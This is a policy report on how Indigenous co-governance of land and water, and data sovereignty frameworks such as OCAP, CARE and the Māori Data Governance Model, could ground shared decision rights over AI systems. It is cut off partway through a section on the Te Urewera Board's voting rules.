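# Indigenous co-governance and data governance as precedents for shared decisions over AI systems

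## What co-governance and decision rights over AI mean

In co-governance, an Indigenous group and a government share formal authority over a decision. Most existing examples concern rivers, lakes, parks and reserves. Indigenous organisations also argue that a people should control how others collect and use data about its members, land and knowledge. AI raises both issues because developers build models from very large collections of text, speech, images and records, some of which come from Indigenous communities, and companies and public agencies then use the models on those same communities. In July 2026 the Asia Indigenous Peoples Pact (2026), an alliance of Indigenous organisations, called on states, the United Nations and technology companies to obtain Indigenous peoples' consent for both the development and use of AI.

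Nobody has much experience of co-governing AI. There is more experience with land, water and data, where some governments have accepted that they may not act without a community's agreement, and others accepted this but later changed their minds. How far that experience applies to AI depends on which decisions are at stake and who holds the power (called a decision right) to make, share or block each one.

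### Co-governance, consultation and self-government

"Co-governance" has no settled meaning, even in New Zealand, where people use the term most. New Zealand's Human Rights Commission, in *Co-governance, human rights and te Tiriti o Waitangi* (2023), applies it to arrangements in which Māori and the Crown (the state as a party to treaties and agreements) share decision-making power, and to those in which Māori exercise a form of self-determination that the state has delegated. This covers river agreements, guaranteed Māori seats in local government and the Māori Health Authority. Chris Finlayson, a former minister for Treaty negotiations, argued in the NZ Herald that the term had only ever described natural-resource agreements that local councils nearly always controlled in the end, and that extending it to the health authority confused people and alarmed some of them.

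The Office of the Auditor-General's 2016 review, *Principles for effectively co-governing natural resources*, uses a stricter test. Under co-governance, the shared body holds ultimate authority, while co-management means working together within another party's administration. Many arrangements called co-governance don't meet that test. The review found that bodies often had equal numbers of tribal and council members, but that councils usually kept the final decision, with the Waikato River Authority as an exception. The partners in one lake agreement told the reviewers they were "one step away from true co-governance". An arrangement's name and its split of seats are therefore poor guides to who has the final say, which has to be checked directly.

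In consultation, a government asks for views but keeps the decision, whereas in self-government a people decides through its own institutions. The Human Rights Commission uses a model from *Matike Mai Aotearoa*, a 2016 report on constitutional change, which describes one sphere where Māori decide for Māori, another where the Crown decides for its people, and a "relational sphere" where they decide together as equals. Co-governance belongs in the relational sphere. The Commission cautions that New Zealand's Parliament is supreme and that any power it delegates remains subject to it. So there is always an override, a power that lets a legislature, a minister or (in the case of AI) a company set a shared decision aside.

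### Five levels of say

Public bodies tend to use words like "engagement" and "partnership" that blur the steps between hearing about a decision and making it. Distinguishing five steps is enough for most purposes.

| Level of say | What the community can do | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Being informed | Learn what someone else has decided | A water company posts a notice that it will shut off the supply on Tuesday |
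| Being consulted | Give a view before someone else decides | A council asks residents about a new bus route, then picks the route itself |
| Deciding jointly | Settle the matter together with the other party | Two parents with shared custody choose a school |
| Giving or refusing consent | Stop a proposal that someone else has made | A patient agrees to an operation or turns it down |
| Deciding alone | Settle the matter without anyone's permission | A choir chooses its own songs |

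A community's say becomes legally binding at the level of joint decision. A council that only consults the community may change its plans in response, but it may also lawfully ignore everything it heard. At joint decision and above, the other party may not lawfully go ahead without the community's agreement or vote.

Consent ranks above joint decision on the list, but it isn't better in every respect. People who decide jointly help write the proposal, whereas people who can only consent or refuse must respond to one that others wrote. Refusal leaves things as they were, which puts people in a strong position when a proposed mine hasn't been dug yet, but a weaker one when a company has already trained the model.

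### The decisions inside an AI system

"A say over AI" is too coarse to mean much, since no single decision produces an AI system. An opinion piece by Gio Lugo Miole and Jonghwi Park, which the United Nations (2026) ran in its magazine *UN Chronicle*, asks for consent throughout design, deployment, evaluation and revision, and for institutions to ask "who has the power to say no". It helps to go one step finer. Suppose a developer wants to build speech recognition for an Indigenous language. Someone then has to decide:

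- what data to collect: which speakers to record, which archives to copy, which songs or stories to leave alone;
- whether to train on it, that is, whether to let software adjust a model's internal numbers until its output fits the recordings (an archive may have held those recordings for decades without any speaker having agreed to this);
- who may use the model: only the community, paying customers on set terms, or anyone at all, if the developer publishes the model file;
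- where to deploy it, since a tool that transcribes tribal radio has a rather different effect in a police interview room;
- how people report errors, who fixes them, and who rules on whether a dialect form is an error in the first place;
- when to withdraw the model, and what then happens to the data and the copies.

Some of these decisions are harder to undo than others. An archivist can delete a recording from an archive, but if a developer has already trained a model on it, the deletion doesn't remove its influence, which training has spread across a great many of the model's parameters. Recalling a published model file is harder still. Other things being equal, an early refusal is therefore more valuable than a late one.

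A community can also have different levels of say over different decisions. It might decide alone what to record, have a right to refuse training, and not be consulted about deployment. Control over data does not always give a community control over the decision that harms it. The Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, a UN advisory body, reported in its draft study *Right of Indigenous Peoples to data* (2025) that New Zealand supermarkets had introduced facial recognition and that the systems had already misidentified Māori shoppers. If a vendor trains such a system on faces from other countries, even full control over Māori data would not affect it, and Māori could influence its use only through a say over deployment.

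Public statements rarely specify who holds decision rights over AI. In the United Nations transcript of a July 2026 panel on AI, representatives of the Sámi Parliament in Norway and of the Australian government both endorse free, prior and informed consent and Indigenous participation across the life of AI systems. The Australian speaker also lists concrete measures, including a national AI plan, ethics principles, a safety institute and a duty of care for online services, but she does not describe any of them as giving First Nations a vote or a right to refuse.

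### Why the claim rests on more than being affected

AI affects many people, including job applicants, patients and anyone whose face passes a camera. Being affected is a good reason to be heard, but the government or company usually judges how much someone is affected. Indigenous peoples base their claim on their authority to govern themselves. They did so before the present states existed, in many cases made treaties with those states, and say they never gave up the authority to decide their own affairs. On that basis, a people may refuse without first proving harm.

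The main international statement of this position is the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted on 13 September 2007. Its preamble, reprinted in Department of Justice Canada's *The United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples* (2020), traces Indigenous rights to the peoples' own "political, economic and social structures" and separately recognises rights under treaties. Article 3 affirms the right to self-determination, and article 4 the right to self-government in internal and local affairs. Article 18 affirms the right of Indigenous peoples to take part, through representatives they choose, in decisions made outside their own institutions. Article 37 affirms their right to have states honour treaties made with them.

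The Declaration is not a treaty, and endorsing it did not change states' domestic law. But according to the Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples' *Free, prior and informed consent* (2018), it applies existing general human rights, above all self-determination and freedom from racial discrimination, to the situation of Indigenous peoples. The study also notes that consent is an old idea in dealings between states and Indigenous nations. The 1868 Treaty of Fort Laramie between the United States and the Oceti Sakowin (Sioux) and Treaty No. 6 of 1876 between the British Crown and the Cree and other nations both refer to it.

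Each word of "free, prior and informed consent" sets a condition. "Free" rules out intimidation and manipulation, and lets an Indigenous people choose its own representatives and shape the process. "Prior" means that talks start while the project is still an idea and leave enough time for the people to decide in its own way. "Informed" requires accurate information, in a language people understand, about the project's size, purpose, reversibility and likely harms. AI developers would find this condition hard to meet because they often can't list a general-purpose model's uses in advance. "Consent" means that the people decides collectively, and in the Expert Mechanism's reading no individual member can hold or exercise the right.

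The main legal dispute is whether all this amounts to a veto, and the Declaration's wording contributes to it. Articles 10 and 29 flatly prohibit relocating Indigenous peoples or storing hazardous materials on their land without consent. Articles 19 and 32, on legislation and on projects affecting land, instead require states to consult and cooperate in good faith "in order to obtain" consent. A government can read that as a duty only to seek consent. The Expert Mechanism treats consent as the objective of consultation and describes a right to say yes or no, so its reading is closer to the fourth level of say than to the second. Article 46 also allows limits on the rights if those limits are lawful, non-discriminatory and strictly necessary.

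Applying the Declaration to AI requires interpretation, because the word "data" does not appear in it. Article 31 gives Indigenous peoples the right to control their cultural heritage, traditional knowledge and oral traditions, which plausibly covers recordings and texts in a training set. In its 2025 draft, the Expert Mechanism finds broader rights over data "implied" in many other articles. It also advises states and companies to follow free, prior and informed consent in AI. This is a serious interpretation, but the Expert Mechanism is an advisory body, so a company breaks no law merely by disregarding it.

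### Te Tiriti o Waitangi and its two texts

In New Zealand the claim to prior authority rests on Te Tiriti o Waitangi, the Treaty of Waitangi, which Māori chiefs and the British Crown first signed on 6 February 1840. Its Māori and English texts differ. In the English text the chiefs cede "sovereignty". In the Māori text they give the Crown kāwanatanga, or governance, a word they knew from Pontius Pilate in the New Testament and from the Governor of New South Wales, according to the Waitangi Tribunal's *Signing of te Tiriti*. Article 2 in English guarantees possession of lands, forests and fisheries, whereas the Māori text upholds rangatiratanga, the chiefs' authority, over lands and taonga, or treasures. More than 500 Māori signed during 1840, but only 39 chiefs signed a sheet with the English text. In 2014 the Tribunal, which inquires into Māori claims against the Crown, found that Māori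 had never ceded sovereignty, as 1News' *Te Tiriti* (2024) recounts. The Treaty's force in domestic law is more limited. Many statutes refer to it and courts use it to interpret legislation, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, so its legal effect depends largely on what Parliament has put into legislation.

### What privacy law leaves out

Data protection law does only some of this work. New Zealand's Privacy Act 2020 restricts what organisations may do with personal information, but it protects identifiable individuals, and the Royal Society Te Apārangi's *Mana Raraunga*, a guide to data sovereignty, notes that it has no provision for the rights of groups. Kukutai (2024) observes in *Indigenous Data Sovereignty and Indigenous Data Governance* that the Act also has no Treaty clause. The Act requires the Privacy Commissioner to take account of cultural perspectives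 on privacy, but in Kukutai's view this has not yet happened in any meaningful way. The Data and Statistics Act 2022 goes further in recognising Māori interests in official data, but it does not specify who owns the data.

A digital map of a people's sacred sites can harm the group even if it contains no names, addresses or health records. The map can lead outsiders to the sites, and the Expert Mechanism warns that digitising such information may end in desecration, with no compensation for the people concerned. Removing personal details, the standard remedy in privacy law, does not prevent this harm. A company that copies the map or trains a model on it has not exposed any identifiable person, so no individual has a privacy complaint to bring.

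AI widens the gap because a model can be used to make decisions about a group without identifying its members. The Royal Society Te Apārangi describes how algorithms often sort people by shared characteristics and then make decisions about the whole category. A developer can build such a system from records without names. Individual consent doesn't close the gap either, because a person who shares a family tree also shares a good deal about cousins who were never asked. Kukutai gives genealogical information as an example of culturally significant material that Māori have few legal means to protect.

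Indigenous data sovereignty aims to fill this gap. It is the claim that Indigenous peoples have inherent rights over data about them, their lands and their knowledge. Indigenous data governance consists of the rules, bodies and agreements used to exercise those rights. Kukutai points out that only Indigenous peoples can realise the sovereignty, but a ministry or a company can adopt the governance. The best-known attempts to put this governance in writing are OCAP, a set of First Nations principles from Canada, and the international CARE principles.

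Collective rights are difficult to apply when members of a group disagree. One speaker may want her recordings used in a commercial model while her elders do not. The Declaration protects both individual and collective rights but does not rank them for such a case. The Expert Mechanism says that each people decides for itself who represents it. This is a sound principle, but a developer who faces two rival councils, or whose dataset draws on four hundred peoples, will still not know whom to ask.

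### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Principles and UN studies are good evidence of what Indigenous peoples ask for, but they offer little evidence that anyone has complied. Kukutai reports that more and more New Zealand agencies write Māori data sovereignty into their documents without meaningfully returning control to Māori. Statutes and signed agreements are stronger evidence because they establish who may lawfully decide and who can override that decision, though a board with a formal vote may still lack the staff to prepare for meetings.

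We need case reports to understand how co-governance works in practice, but they can leave outcomes unmeasured. The Office of the Auditor-General examined eight arrangements and interviewed 54 people, most of them in governance or operational roles, which is a sound way to learn what participants think makes a partnership work. The office did not assess whether the arrangements improved the environment, because in most cases it was too early to tell. Surveys and audits cover more institutions in less depth, and an auditor who scores published policies may learn little about how institutions act.

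A working AI system under Indigenous control shows that such control is possible with that system's scale, funding and unusually determined staff, but not that a large company would accept the same terms. Technical tests show only whether engineers can remove a community's data from a trained model or correct what the model does. A right to withdraw data after training is much weaker if engineers can't remove it, and even if they can, someone still needs the legal power to make them do it.

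Court cases and inquiries reveal documents and testimony that no survey would reach, but they cover only disputes that somebody had the money and standing to pursue, and a settlement may leave the legal question open. Agreements that governments later weakened or ended are the best test of whether a binding say lasts once it becomes inconvenient, but they are a skewed sample because people have little reason to write about arrangements that quietly keep working.

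## What OCAP, CARE and the Māori Data Governance Model ask for

OCAP, CARE and the Māori Data Governance Model set out what Indigenous organisations want. They are not laws, and a company or ministry has no legal duty to follow them unless a contract, funding rule or statute has adopted them. Their exact wording still matters because people copy it into agreements and turn it into audit checklists. In some passages the organisations claim a power to decide, but in many others they only ask whoever already has that power to behave well.

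### OCAP, and why possession is separate from ownership

The national steering committee of the First Nations and Inuit Regional Longitudinal Health Survey, in Canada, established the OCAP principles at a meeting in 1998, according to the First Nations Information Governance Centre's *The First Nations Principles of OCAP®*. The acronym was originally OCA, for ownership, control and access, and the Centre credits it to Cathryn George, who represented the Association of Iroquois and Allied Indians. The committee soon added a P for possession. The Centre, a non-profit that grew out of that committee, now owns the OCAP trademark.

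Outsiders had long chosen what to study in First Nations communities, run the projects and kept the results. People there complained of being "Researched to Death". The Centre also says OCAP is needed because no law or concept in Western society recognises a community's rights in its own information.

Under OCAP, ownership means that a community owns its information collectively, as a person owns their personal information. Control covers every stage of research and information management, including planning, resources and review. Access means that First Nations can get data about themselves wherever it is held, and can decide who else sees their collective information. Possession means physical control of the data, which the Centre describes as the mechanism for asserting and protecting ownership.

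Possession matters because a community can own data and still have no control over how others use it. Suppose a First Nation owns the answers to a diabetes survey, but a federal department keeps the only copy. Even if the department accepts that ownership, it can link the answers to other records, pass them to a university or lose them. The First Nation will find out afterwards, if at all, and on the Centre's account it has little law to rely on if it complains. If the First Nation keeps the only copy on its own server, the department has to ask before it can use the answers.

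Possession matters even more with AI because training requires a copy. A developer who has the recordings can train on them regardless of the ownership clause. Māori organisations have reached the same conclusion. RNZ (2026) reported on Te Pā Tūwatawata, a storage network that encrypts data so that only the group that deposited it has the keys. Its principal adviser, Erena Mikaere, called sovereign digital systems a precondition for self-determination. She also said that others hold much of the older audio and video, and encryption can't recover those copies.

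The Centre asserts in one place that First Nations "alone" control data collection in their communities, which is the highest of the five levels of say. But its definition of control is weaker, stating only that First Nations are "within their rights to seek control". A government could agree with that definition and still turn down every request. Anyone writing OCAP into a contract would do well to choose between the two wordings.

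OCAP applies specifically to First Nations, not to Inuit, Métis or Indigenous peoples elsewhere. Each First Nation may also interpret it differently, since the Centre says it is "not a doctrine or a prescription". Communities have put it into practice by passing privacy laws, setting up research review committees and signing data-sharing agreements. The Centre applied to trademark OCAP after finding that researchers and others were misrepresenting it, and Canada's intellectual property office approved the logos in 2014 and the acronyms in 2015. The Centre can now object when someone misuses the name, but a company that takes First Nations data without mentioning OCAP doesn't infringe the trademark.

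### CARE as an answer to FAIR

CARE responds to the FAIR principles, which a group of scientists and publishers proposed in 2016 to make research data more useful. FAIR stands for findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. A dataset meets these principles if people and software can locate it through a stable identifier, retrieve it by a standard procedure, combine it with other data and see from its licence what they may do with it. FAIR data doesn't have to be open, since retrieving it can require a login or a request for permission, but FAIR doesn't specify whose permission a user needs.

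An archive of Indigenous-language recordings could therefore meet every FAIR principle even if none of the speakers agreed to its publication. It would also be close to ideal for an AI developer, because FAIR provides what the developer wants, which is plenty of well-labelled files in a standard format with a permissive licence.

The Global Indigenous Data Alliance, a network of Indigenous data experts, developed CARE in 2019 to address gaps in existing data standards, according to *IKTRACE* (2026), a paper on software for identifying Indigenous knowledge in academic literature. Unlike FAIR, which concerns the properties of data, CARE concerns people and purposes. CARE has four principles, each with three parts.

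| CARE principle | Its three parts | Who decides? |
|---|---|---|
| Collective benefit | Inclusive development and innovation; better governance and citizen engagement; equitable outcomes | Unspecified. Institutions have a duty to support and share benefits |
| Authority to control | Recognition of rights and interests, including consent to the collection and use of data; data that peoples need to govern themselves; Indigenous governance of data | Indigenous peoples and their governing bodies |
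| Responsibility | Positive relationships; skills and capacity in communities; support for Indigenous languages and worldviews | Unspecified. The duties fall on those who work with the data |
| Ethics | Less harm and more benefit; justice; attention to future use | Partly specified. Communities' own view of harm counts, and ethical processes must include their representatives |

Of the four CARE principles, only authority to control clearly specifies who makes decisions. A company could do much of what the other three require by funding scholarships, publishing an annual report on community benefits and putting two elders on an ethics panel, while still making every decision itself. An institution that says it "follows CARE" therefore reveals little until it explains how it applies authority to control.

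Authority to control also covers two different things. "Data for governance" means that a people gets the data it needs to run its own affairs, such as school results or water quality. "Governance of data" means that it makes the rules for data about itself. An agency can provide data for governance by sharing a download link, without giving up any power. West (2025) reports in *Transforming data ecosystems in Aotearoa New Zealand* that the alliance expanded these two ideas in 2023 into twelve rights, including a right to consent and a right to refuse certain uses of data. These rights are more precise than CARE. The right to privacy is weaker on withdrawal, because it includes only "requesting" omission or erasure, which the holder of the data could refuse.

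Communities can turn CARE into decision rights, but they have to write the rules themselves, because the CARE principles don't specify who approves a project, what they must see or when. *Bridging Psychometric and Content Development Practices with AI* (2025) describes one case from KĀʻEO, a Hawaiian-language school assessment programme. The programme's AI policy aligns with CARE and requires a formal plan for every AI project, covering its purpose, benefits, weaknesses and social and cultural effects. The KĀʻEO team has to approve the plan before anyone implements it.

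### What the Māori Data Governance Model covers

*Māori Data Governance Model* (Kukutai, Campbell-Kamariera and colleagues, 2023), the longest of these texts, sets out how New Zealand's whole public service should govern Māori data. It was written for Te Kāhui Raraunga, the operational arm of a group of iwi leaders concerned with data, under the Mana Ōrite agreement between those leaders and the national statistics agency. Officials in the working group left the drafting to its Māori members and looked into how agencies could implement the model.

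Kukutai and colleagues define Māori data as digital or digitisable information or knowledge that is "about, from or connected to Māori", including data on population, place, culture and environment. They propose two systems for it. Māori and the Crown would share power over the government's data system, which corresponds to joint decision. Iwi and hapū would also have a self-determining system outside government for their own data, where they would decide alone. The Model deals mainly with the government's system because agencies hold so much of the data, but Kukutai and colleagues consider both systems necessary. They compare the two systems to the hulls of a double-hulled canoe, and say that nearly all the money has gone to the government's hull.

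Five values run through the Model:

- Nurture data as a taonga, meaning an inherited treasure that needs active protection.
- Put iwi-Māori data in iwi-Māori hands. Agencies should adopt a Māori-created definition of Māori data, pay for the technology to transfer it and remove barriers to its use.
- Be accountable for decisions about data.
- Use data for good, with avoidance of harm as the minimum.
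- Decolonise data systems, which includes moving control over Māori data back to Māori.

The values about putting data in Māori hands and decolonising systems would shift power to Māori. An agency could sincerely nurture Māori data, be accountable for it and use it well without giving up any power.

The eight pillars, or pou, turn the values into areas of work: workforce and skills; infrastructure; collection; protection; access, sharing and repatriation (the return of data to its Indigenous rights-holders); use and reuse; quality and system integrity; and classification. Kukutai and colleagues want agencies to work on all eight, so that none invests in collecting data without protecting it. Classification supports the other seven because an agency can hardly apply stricter rules to sensitive genealogies until it knows which files contain them.

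Under the workforce pillar, which covers much more than training, agencies are meant to stop producing what the Palawa scholar Maggie Walter calls "BADDR" data. This is data that blames Indigenous people, aggregates them misleadingly, strips away context, focuses on deficits or restricts their access. Kukutai and colleagues give the example of a 2010 Ministry of Social Development report on children who had come into contact with care and protection services or the youth justice system. The analysts calculated what these children later cost the prison service, to target early intervention. Their models contained no ethnic identifier, but Māori children were still heavily over-represented in the results because they were heavily over-represented in the data.

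The Model is unusually specific about who should make decisions on data infrastructure. Māori should be "shared decision-makers" on new government data systems that affect Māori data, on continuing investment, and on new applications of existing systems such as the Integrated Data Infrastructure, a large research database of de-identified records about people and households. They should also share in decisions to decommission harmful systems. This is a significant demand because public bodies often consult people before launching a system but rarely give them a vote on shutting it down.

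### The Authority layer

The Authority layer, which Kukutai and colleagues place above the pillars, consists of the offices, policies and laws that would make agencies comply. The workshops that preceded the Model included senior people from 16 agencies, and many participants wanted a Chief Māori Data Steward equal in standing to the existing Government Chief Data Steward. The new steward would have comparable staff and money, and Māori would determine the work plan. The steward could monitor agencies, hold them to account for breaches and set expectations for private companies, including multinationals.

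Kukutai and colleagues suggest that an independent statutory body might work better than another role inside an existing department. One of their examples is the Māori Health Authority, which Parliament abolished in 2024.

Standards would be quicker to introduce because the legal process for setting them already exists. Under section 57 of the Public Service Act 2020, an official who leads a subject across government can set a standard, and the head of any agency that the standard covers has to put it into practice. When the Model appeared, four mandatory data standards covered dates of birth, names, street addresses, and gender and sex. A Māori data standard could be added, but only if a minister approved it, so the government would keep its power to override.

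The Model also lists possible policies. Government could ban agencies from storing certain kinds of Māori data overseas, publish a register of breaches, require impact assessments, and send in auditors and inspectors. It could write compliance into chief executives' performance agreements. It could also attach conditions to procurement, which would extend the requirements to vendors of AI products such as facial recognition. These measures would help enforce rules, but they wouldn't by themselves give Māori a say in what the rules are, because ministers could still write them alone.

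Legislation could provide both. Kukutai and colleagues note that the Privacy Commissioner can already issue codes of practice, so a Māori data privacy code wouldn't need a new Act. Their larger aim is a dedicated statute on Māori data sovereignty, and they cite the 2017 Act that made the Whanganui River a legal person as a precedent. They describe legislative change as a longer-term goal.

Without the right mechanisms, they write, the Model "risks being diluted to voluntary guidance" and would fail to bring about the necessary changes. The workshops had shown "no appetite for yet more advisory committees". The risk of dilution was real, as shown by the New Zealand Government's *Māori, Pacific Peoples, ethnic communities and GenAI*, a page of advice for public servants on generative AI, which lists the Model under "Recommended reading".

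### What Māori and First Nations leaders asked for on AI in 2025

Te Kāhui Raraunga followed the Model with a Māori AI Governance Framework in October 2025. A system may treat people unfairly even if its developer obtained every record properly, so the framework adds safeguards for systems already in use. According to RNZ's *Iwi leaders unveil AI safeguards to protect Māori data* (2025), these include regular monitoring for bias, clear accountability and the ability to exit or change a system if prejudice or stereotyping emerges. Te Kāhui Raraunga also recommended an independent monitoring body, a public register of the algorithms that agencies use and a single AI policy for all of government.

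A register only informs people, which is the lowest level of say, but they can't contest an algorithm they have never heard of. The independent monitor would stop agencies from assessing themselves. Exit is potentially the strongest safeguard, depending on who can trigger it. If Māori representatives can, they have a right to withdraw consent, but if only the agency can, they have to ask it to stop using the algorithm. RNZ doesn't specify who can, and it describes Te Kāhui Raraunga as urging agencies to adopt the framework, so for now agencies can choose whether to do so. To exit in practice, an agency also needs a contract it can end and another way to deliver the service.

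Consent to reuse is another concern. Kirikowhai Mikaere, Te Kāhui Raraunga's lead technician, told RNZ that people had provided data "but not really with the permission" to use it in AI. On this view, someone who filled in a health form ten years ago agreed to the use of their data for treatment and perhaps for statistics, so an agency that now wants to train a model on it needs to ask again.

Te Kāhui Raraunga also called for an overhaul of the Algorithm Charter, a set of voluntary commitments that New Zealand agencies sign about their use of algorithms. The policy writer johnielb, in *The Algorithm Charter has yet to develop into the world-class framework*, found that the government had promised a central AI register by 2027 and had appointed an expert AI panel that lacked oversight powers. The voluntary Charter calls for an Indigenous perspective in development. Canada's federal directive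 on automated decisions doesn't require departments to consider one, though it does oblige them to publish their impact assessments.

In Canada, First Nations chiefs made their own demands shortly afterwards. On 3 December 2025 they adopted Resolution 45/2025 by consensus at a meeting of the Assembly of First Nations, the national body that represents First Nations. *Support for a First Nations Approach to Artificial Intelligence* (2025), as the resolution is titled, records several grievances. Outsiders had used First Nations data without authorisation to make products that misrepresented First Nations languages. The government had convened a task force on AI strategy with no seat for the Assembly. Canada had also signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which the chiefs said did not consider Indigenous rights.

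The resolution makes three kinds of statement, which differ in force. The chiefs *direct* the Assembly's own committee to produce a national strategy on AI and First Nations data by December 2026, which is an internal instruction. They *affirm* that First Nations will control what data they share, how it is governed and who may access "data products". They also *call on* others to act, but this is not binding. The Assembly is to submit a First Nations policy to the federal government, with "strict regulations" consistent with OCAP. The regulations would guarantee transparency about how any AI is created and operated, and payment for the use of First Nations data and knowledge.

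The resolution's most far-reaching request is for Canada to obtain the free, prior and informed consent of any First Nation that may be affected by the federal government's use of AI in delivering services. Canada would need this consent to deploy an AI system, whatever data the vendor used. The chiefs give as examples access to information requests, Non-Insured Health Benefits (federal cover for things like medicines and dental care) and Jordan's Principle, under which First Nations children should get the services they need without waiting for governments to settle who pays.

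It would also be hard to carry out. Canada has more than 600 First Nations, and a national system for processing health claims would affect nearly all of them. If 400 agree and 50 refuse, the department could run two systems, abandon the plan or go ahead over the objections. The resolution doesn't settle which it should do, although it protects each First Nation's freedom to pursue its own approach to AI.

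### Which AI decisions each text reaches

The table lists each text's demands alongside the six AI decisions from the previous section. Governments and companies have mostly not agreed to these demands.

| Decision | OCAP | CARE | Māori Data Governance Model | Māori AI framework, as RNZ reported it | AFN Resolution 45/2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What data to collect | Deciding alone | Consent | Deciding jointly in government systems; alone for iwi and hapū data | Builds on the Model | Deciding alone |
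| Whether to train on it | Deciding alone, if training counts as use | Consent, if training counts as use | Same as for collection, if training counts as use | Builds on the Model | Deciding alone, with compensation |
| Who may use the model | Covers access to data only | Covers access to data only | Authority over who accesses the data and why | No specific right | Deciding alone, if a model is a "data product" |
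| Where to deploy it | No specific right | Representation in ethical processes | Deciding jointly on new applications of government data systems | Being informed, through a register | Consent, for federal services |
| How to find and fix errors | No specific right | Community's view of harm counts | Audits and a register of breaches | Bias monitoring and an independent monitor | Being informed, through transparency |
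| When to withdraw it | Control of data in the community's possession | No specific right | Deciding jointly on decommissioning | Exit or change; trigger unspecified | No specific right |

The claims in these frameworks are strongest over data collection and weaker once a model exists. This is unsurprising for OCAP, which was developed in 1998 with health surveys in mind. But a community that relies on these texts has little say over correcting a model's mistakes.

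A shorter text from New Zealand, Tikanga in Technology's *Principles of Māori Algorithmic Sovereignty* (2023), fills the gap on paper. It claims a Māori right to control the development and use of an algorithm, including its motives, design, inputs, maintenance and deployment, and the interpretation of its outputs. That right covers nearly every row of the table at the highest level. A government would find this claim the hardest to accept for a system serving the whole population, because other people also have a stake in the design.

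### Objections and replies

The most common complaint about these texts is that nobody has to follow them, and it comes largely from their supporters. West, who uses the Māori Data Governance Model as the framework for her own report, finds that voluntary uptake and a lack of enforceable mechanisms have left Māori data sovereignty "optional or aspirational" in mainstream systems. data.govt.nz's *Maori data and AI guidance for business* describes Māori data sovereignty as the right of Māori to collect and own their data and choose who uses it, but businesses don't have to act on the guidance. Kukutai and colleagues agree with the criticism, and their remedy is in effect the Authority layer, which only ministers and Parliament can supply.

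A fairer criticism is that the frameworks are vague. Two honest officials could disagree completely about what "use data for good" requires. The First Nations Information Governance Centre answers that a fixed rulebook would take away each First Nation's right to decide for itself. Kukutai and colleagues say that a model for changing a whole system has to be high-level and that agencies must adapt it to their own circumstances. There is some evidence that the Māori Data Governance Model can be made specific. West describes how Sterling and colleagues turned it into an audit tool with 24 criteria, though they had to devise the tests themselves. When they applied the tool to New Zealand's COVID contact-tracing app, the app met seven criteria, partly met eight and failed nine.

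The more damaging vagueness is about who can give approval. *Data Findability, Governance, and Community Engagement for Māori Research Data Sovereignty* (2026) interprets the Model as requiring Māori authority "at appropriate scales", which might mean iwi, hapū or other Māori collectives. That is enough guidance for a university with a dataset on one hapū, but not for one whose health records cover dozens of iwi. Nor can the university appoint itself as the authority, because the paper says institutions may support Māori data sovereignty but never claim to possess it.

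The definition of Māori data is also very broad. Almost any dataset about New Zealand is "connected to Māori" in some way, including the census, a soil survey, a newspaper archive, or readings from a weather station on ancestral land. A language model trained on New Zealand websites would certainly contain Māori data. If every such use required a joint decision, developers couldn't comply and Māori organisations would receive more requests than they could review, so approval would probably become a formality.

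The definition is broad because a narrow one would reopen the gap that privacy law leaves around groups and places. Kukutai and colleagues write that some kinds of Māori data may need more specific protection because of their sensitivity, value or context of use, and the classification pillar is meant to sort them. A broad definition could work well with graded duties but is close to unusable without them. Agencies haven't waited for a common definition. MFAT's *Māori Data Governance Strategy* (2024), from New Zealand's foreign ministry, includes its own detailed one. A workshop notice in ARANZ's *Webinar series*, from the country's archives and records association, reports that most organisations lack a working definition. If each agency writes its own, the same file could be Māori data in one ministry and ordinary data in another.

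Kukutai and colleagues say the Model makes the conditions of access to Māori data more explicit and doesn't stop non-Māori from accessing it. Mikaere likewise told RNZ that Māori data sovereignty is "not about restriction". Scientists may still object that these frameworks conflict with open science, in which researchers share data so that others can check and build on it. But Kukutai and colleagues note that the Research Data Alliance and UNESCO's Recommendation on Open Science have affirmed or adopted CARE, which suggests that prominent advocates of sharing don't see CARE and open science as incompatible.

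For many datasets that is right. An archive can publish a catalogue entry that makes recordings findable and let a community decide who hears them, which satisfies both FAIR and CARE. The two conflict when a scientist wants an open licence, because it permits uses that nobody has thought of yet, and consent to those uses can't be informed. A people that published its recordings under an open licence in 2015 could not have known that companies would train speech models on them, and it can't now withdraw the licence from everyone who has a copy. Case-by-case consent avoids this problem, but researchers who want to replicate a result have to wait for permission and may not get it.

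## Land and water agreements that give Indigenous groups binding votes

Indigenous groups in parts of New Zealand and Canada already have a binding say over forests, rivers and mines, similar to the say that OCAP, CARE and the Māori Data Governance Model would give them over data. The five arrangements compared here cover Te Urewera, the Waikato River and the Whanganui River in New Zealand, and Gwaii Haanas and two Tahltan mining projects in British Columbia. The Whanganui arrangement is the best known, but it gives Māori fewer binding votes than its reputation suggests.

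### Te Urewera and its Board

Te Urewera is a forest in the North Island and the homeland of Tūhoe, an iwi (Māori tribe). The Crown made it a national park in 1954. New Zealand's *Te Urewera Act 2014* ended its status as a park and Crown property, made Te Urewera a legal person, and transferred about 208,700 hectares to it. Like a company, Te Urewera can own land but needs people to act for it, and the Te Urewera Board has that role.

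For the first three years the Board had eight members, four appointed by the Tūhoe trustees and four by ministers. It now has nine, six appointed by the trustees and three by the Minister of Conservation, and the chair must be one of the trustees' appointees. According to the explanatory note in New Zealand Legislation's *Te Urewera–Tūhoe Bill* (2013), members serve Te Urewera and do not act on behalf of whoever appointed them, so "Tūhoe votes" and "Crown votes" are shorthand. But either appointer can remove its own members at any time, which must weigh on a member who is considering voting against their appointer's wishes.

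The Board writes the ten-year management plan, makes bylaws, sets yearly priorities and grants permits for hunting, farming, roads and businesses. It can only recommend adding or removing land, and removal requires an Act of Parliament.

Other iwi with ties to the area have less say. In the Tāwhiuau area, the Board cannot make decisions inconsistent with Ngāti Manawa values. Ngāti Ruapani, who left the Tūhoe negotiations in 2008, got only a promise of talks towards a memorandum of understanding. Their own settlement adds about 12,000 hectares to Te Urewera, according to the National Party's *Crown settles with Ngāti Ruapani mai Waikaremoana*, but the explanatory note in New Zealand Legislation's *Ngāti Ruapani mai Waikaremoana Claims Settlement Bill* does not list a seat on the Board among the settlement's terms.

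### Which votes carry a decision

Board members must first try for unanimity on eleven kinds of decision, including the management plan and bylaws. If the chair thinks unanimity is impracticable, the Board tries for consensus, which the Act defines as the absence of a formally recorded dissent from anyone present. All other decisions start with consensus. The chair may call a vote only if consensus fails.

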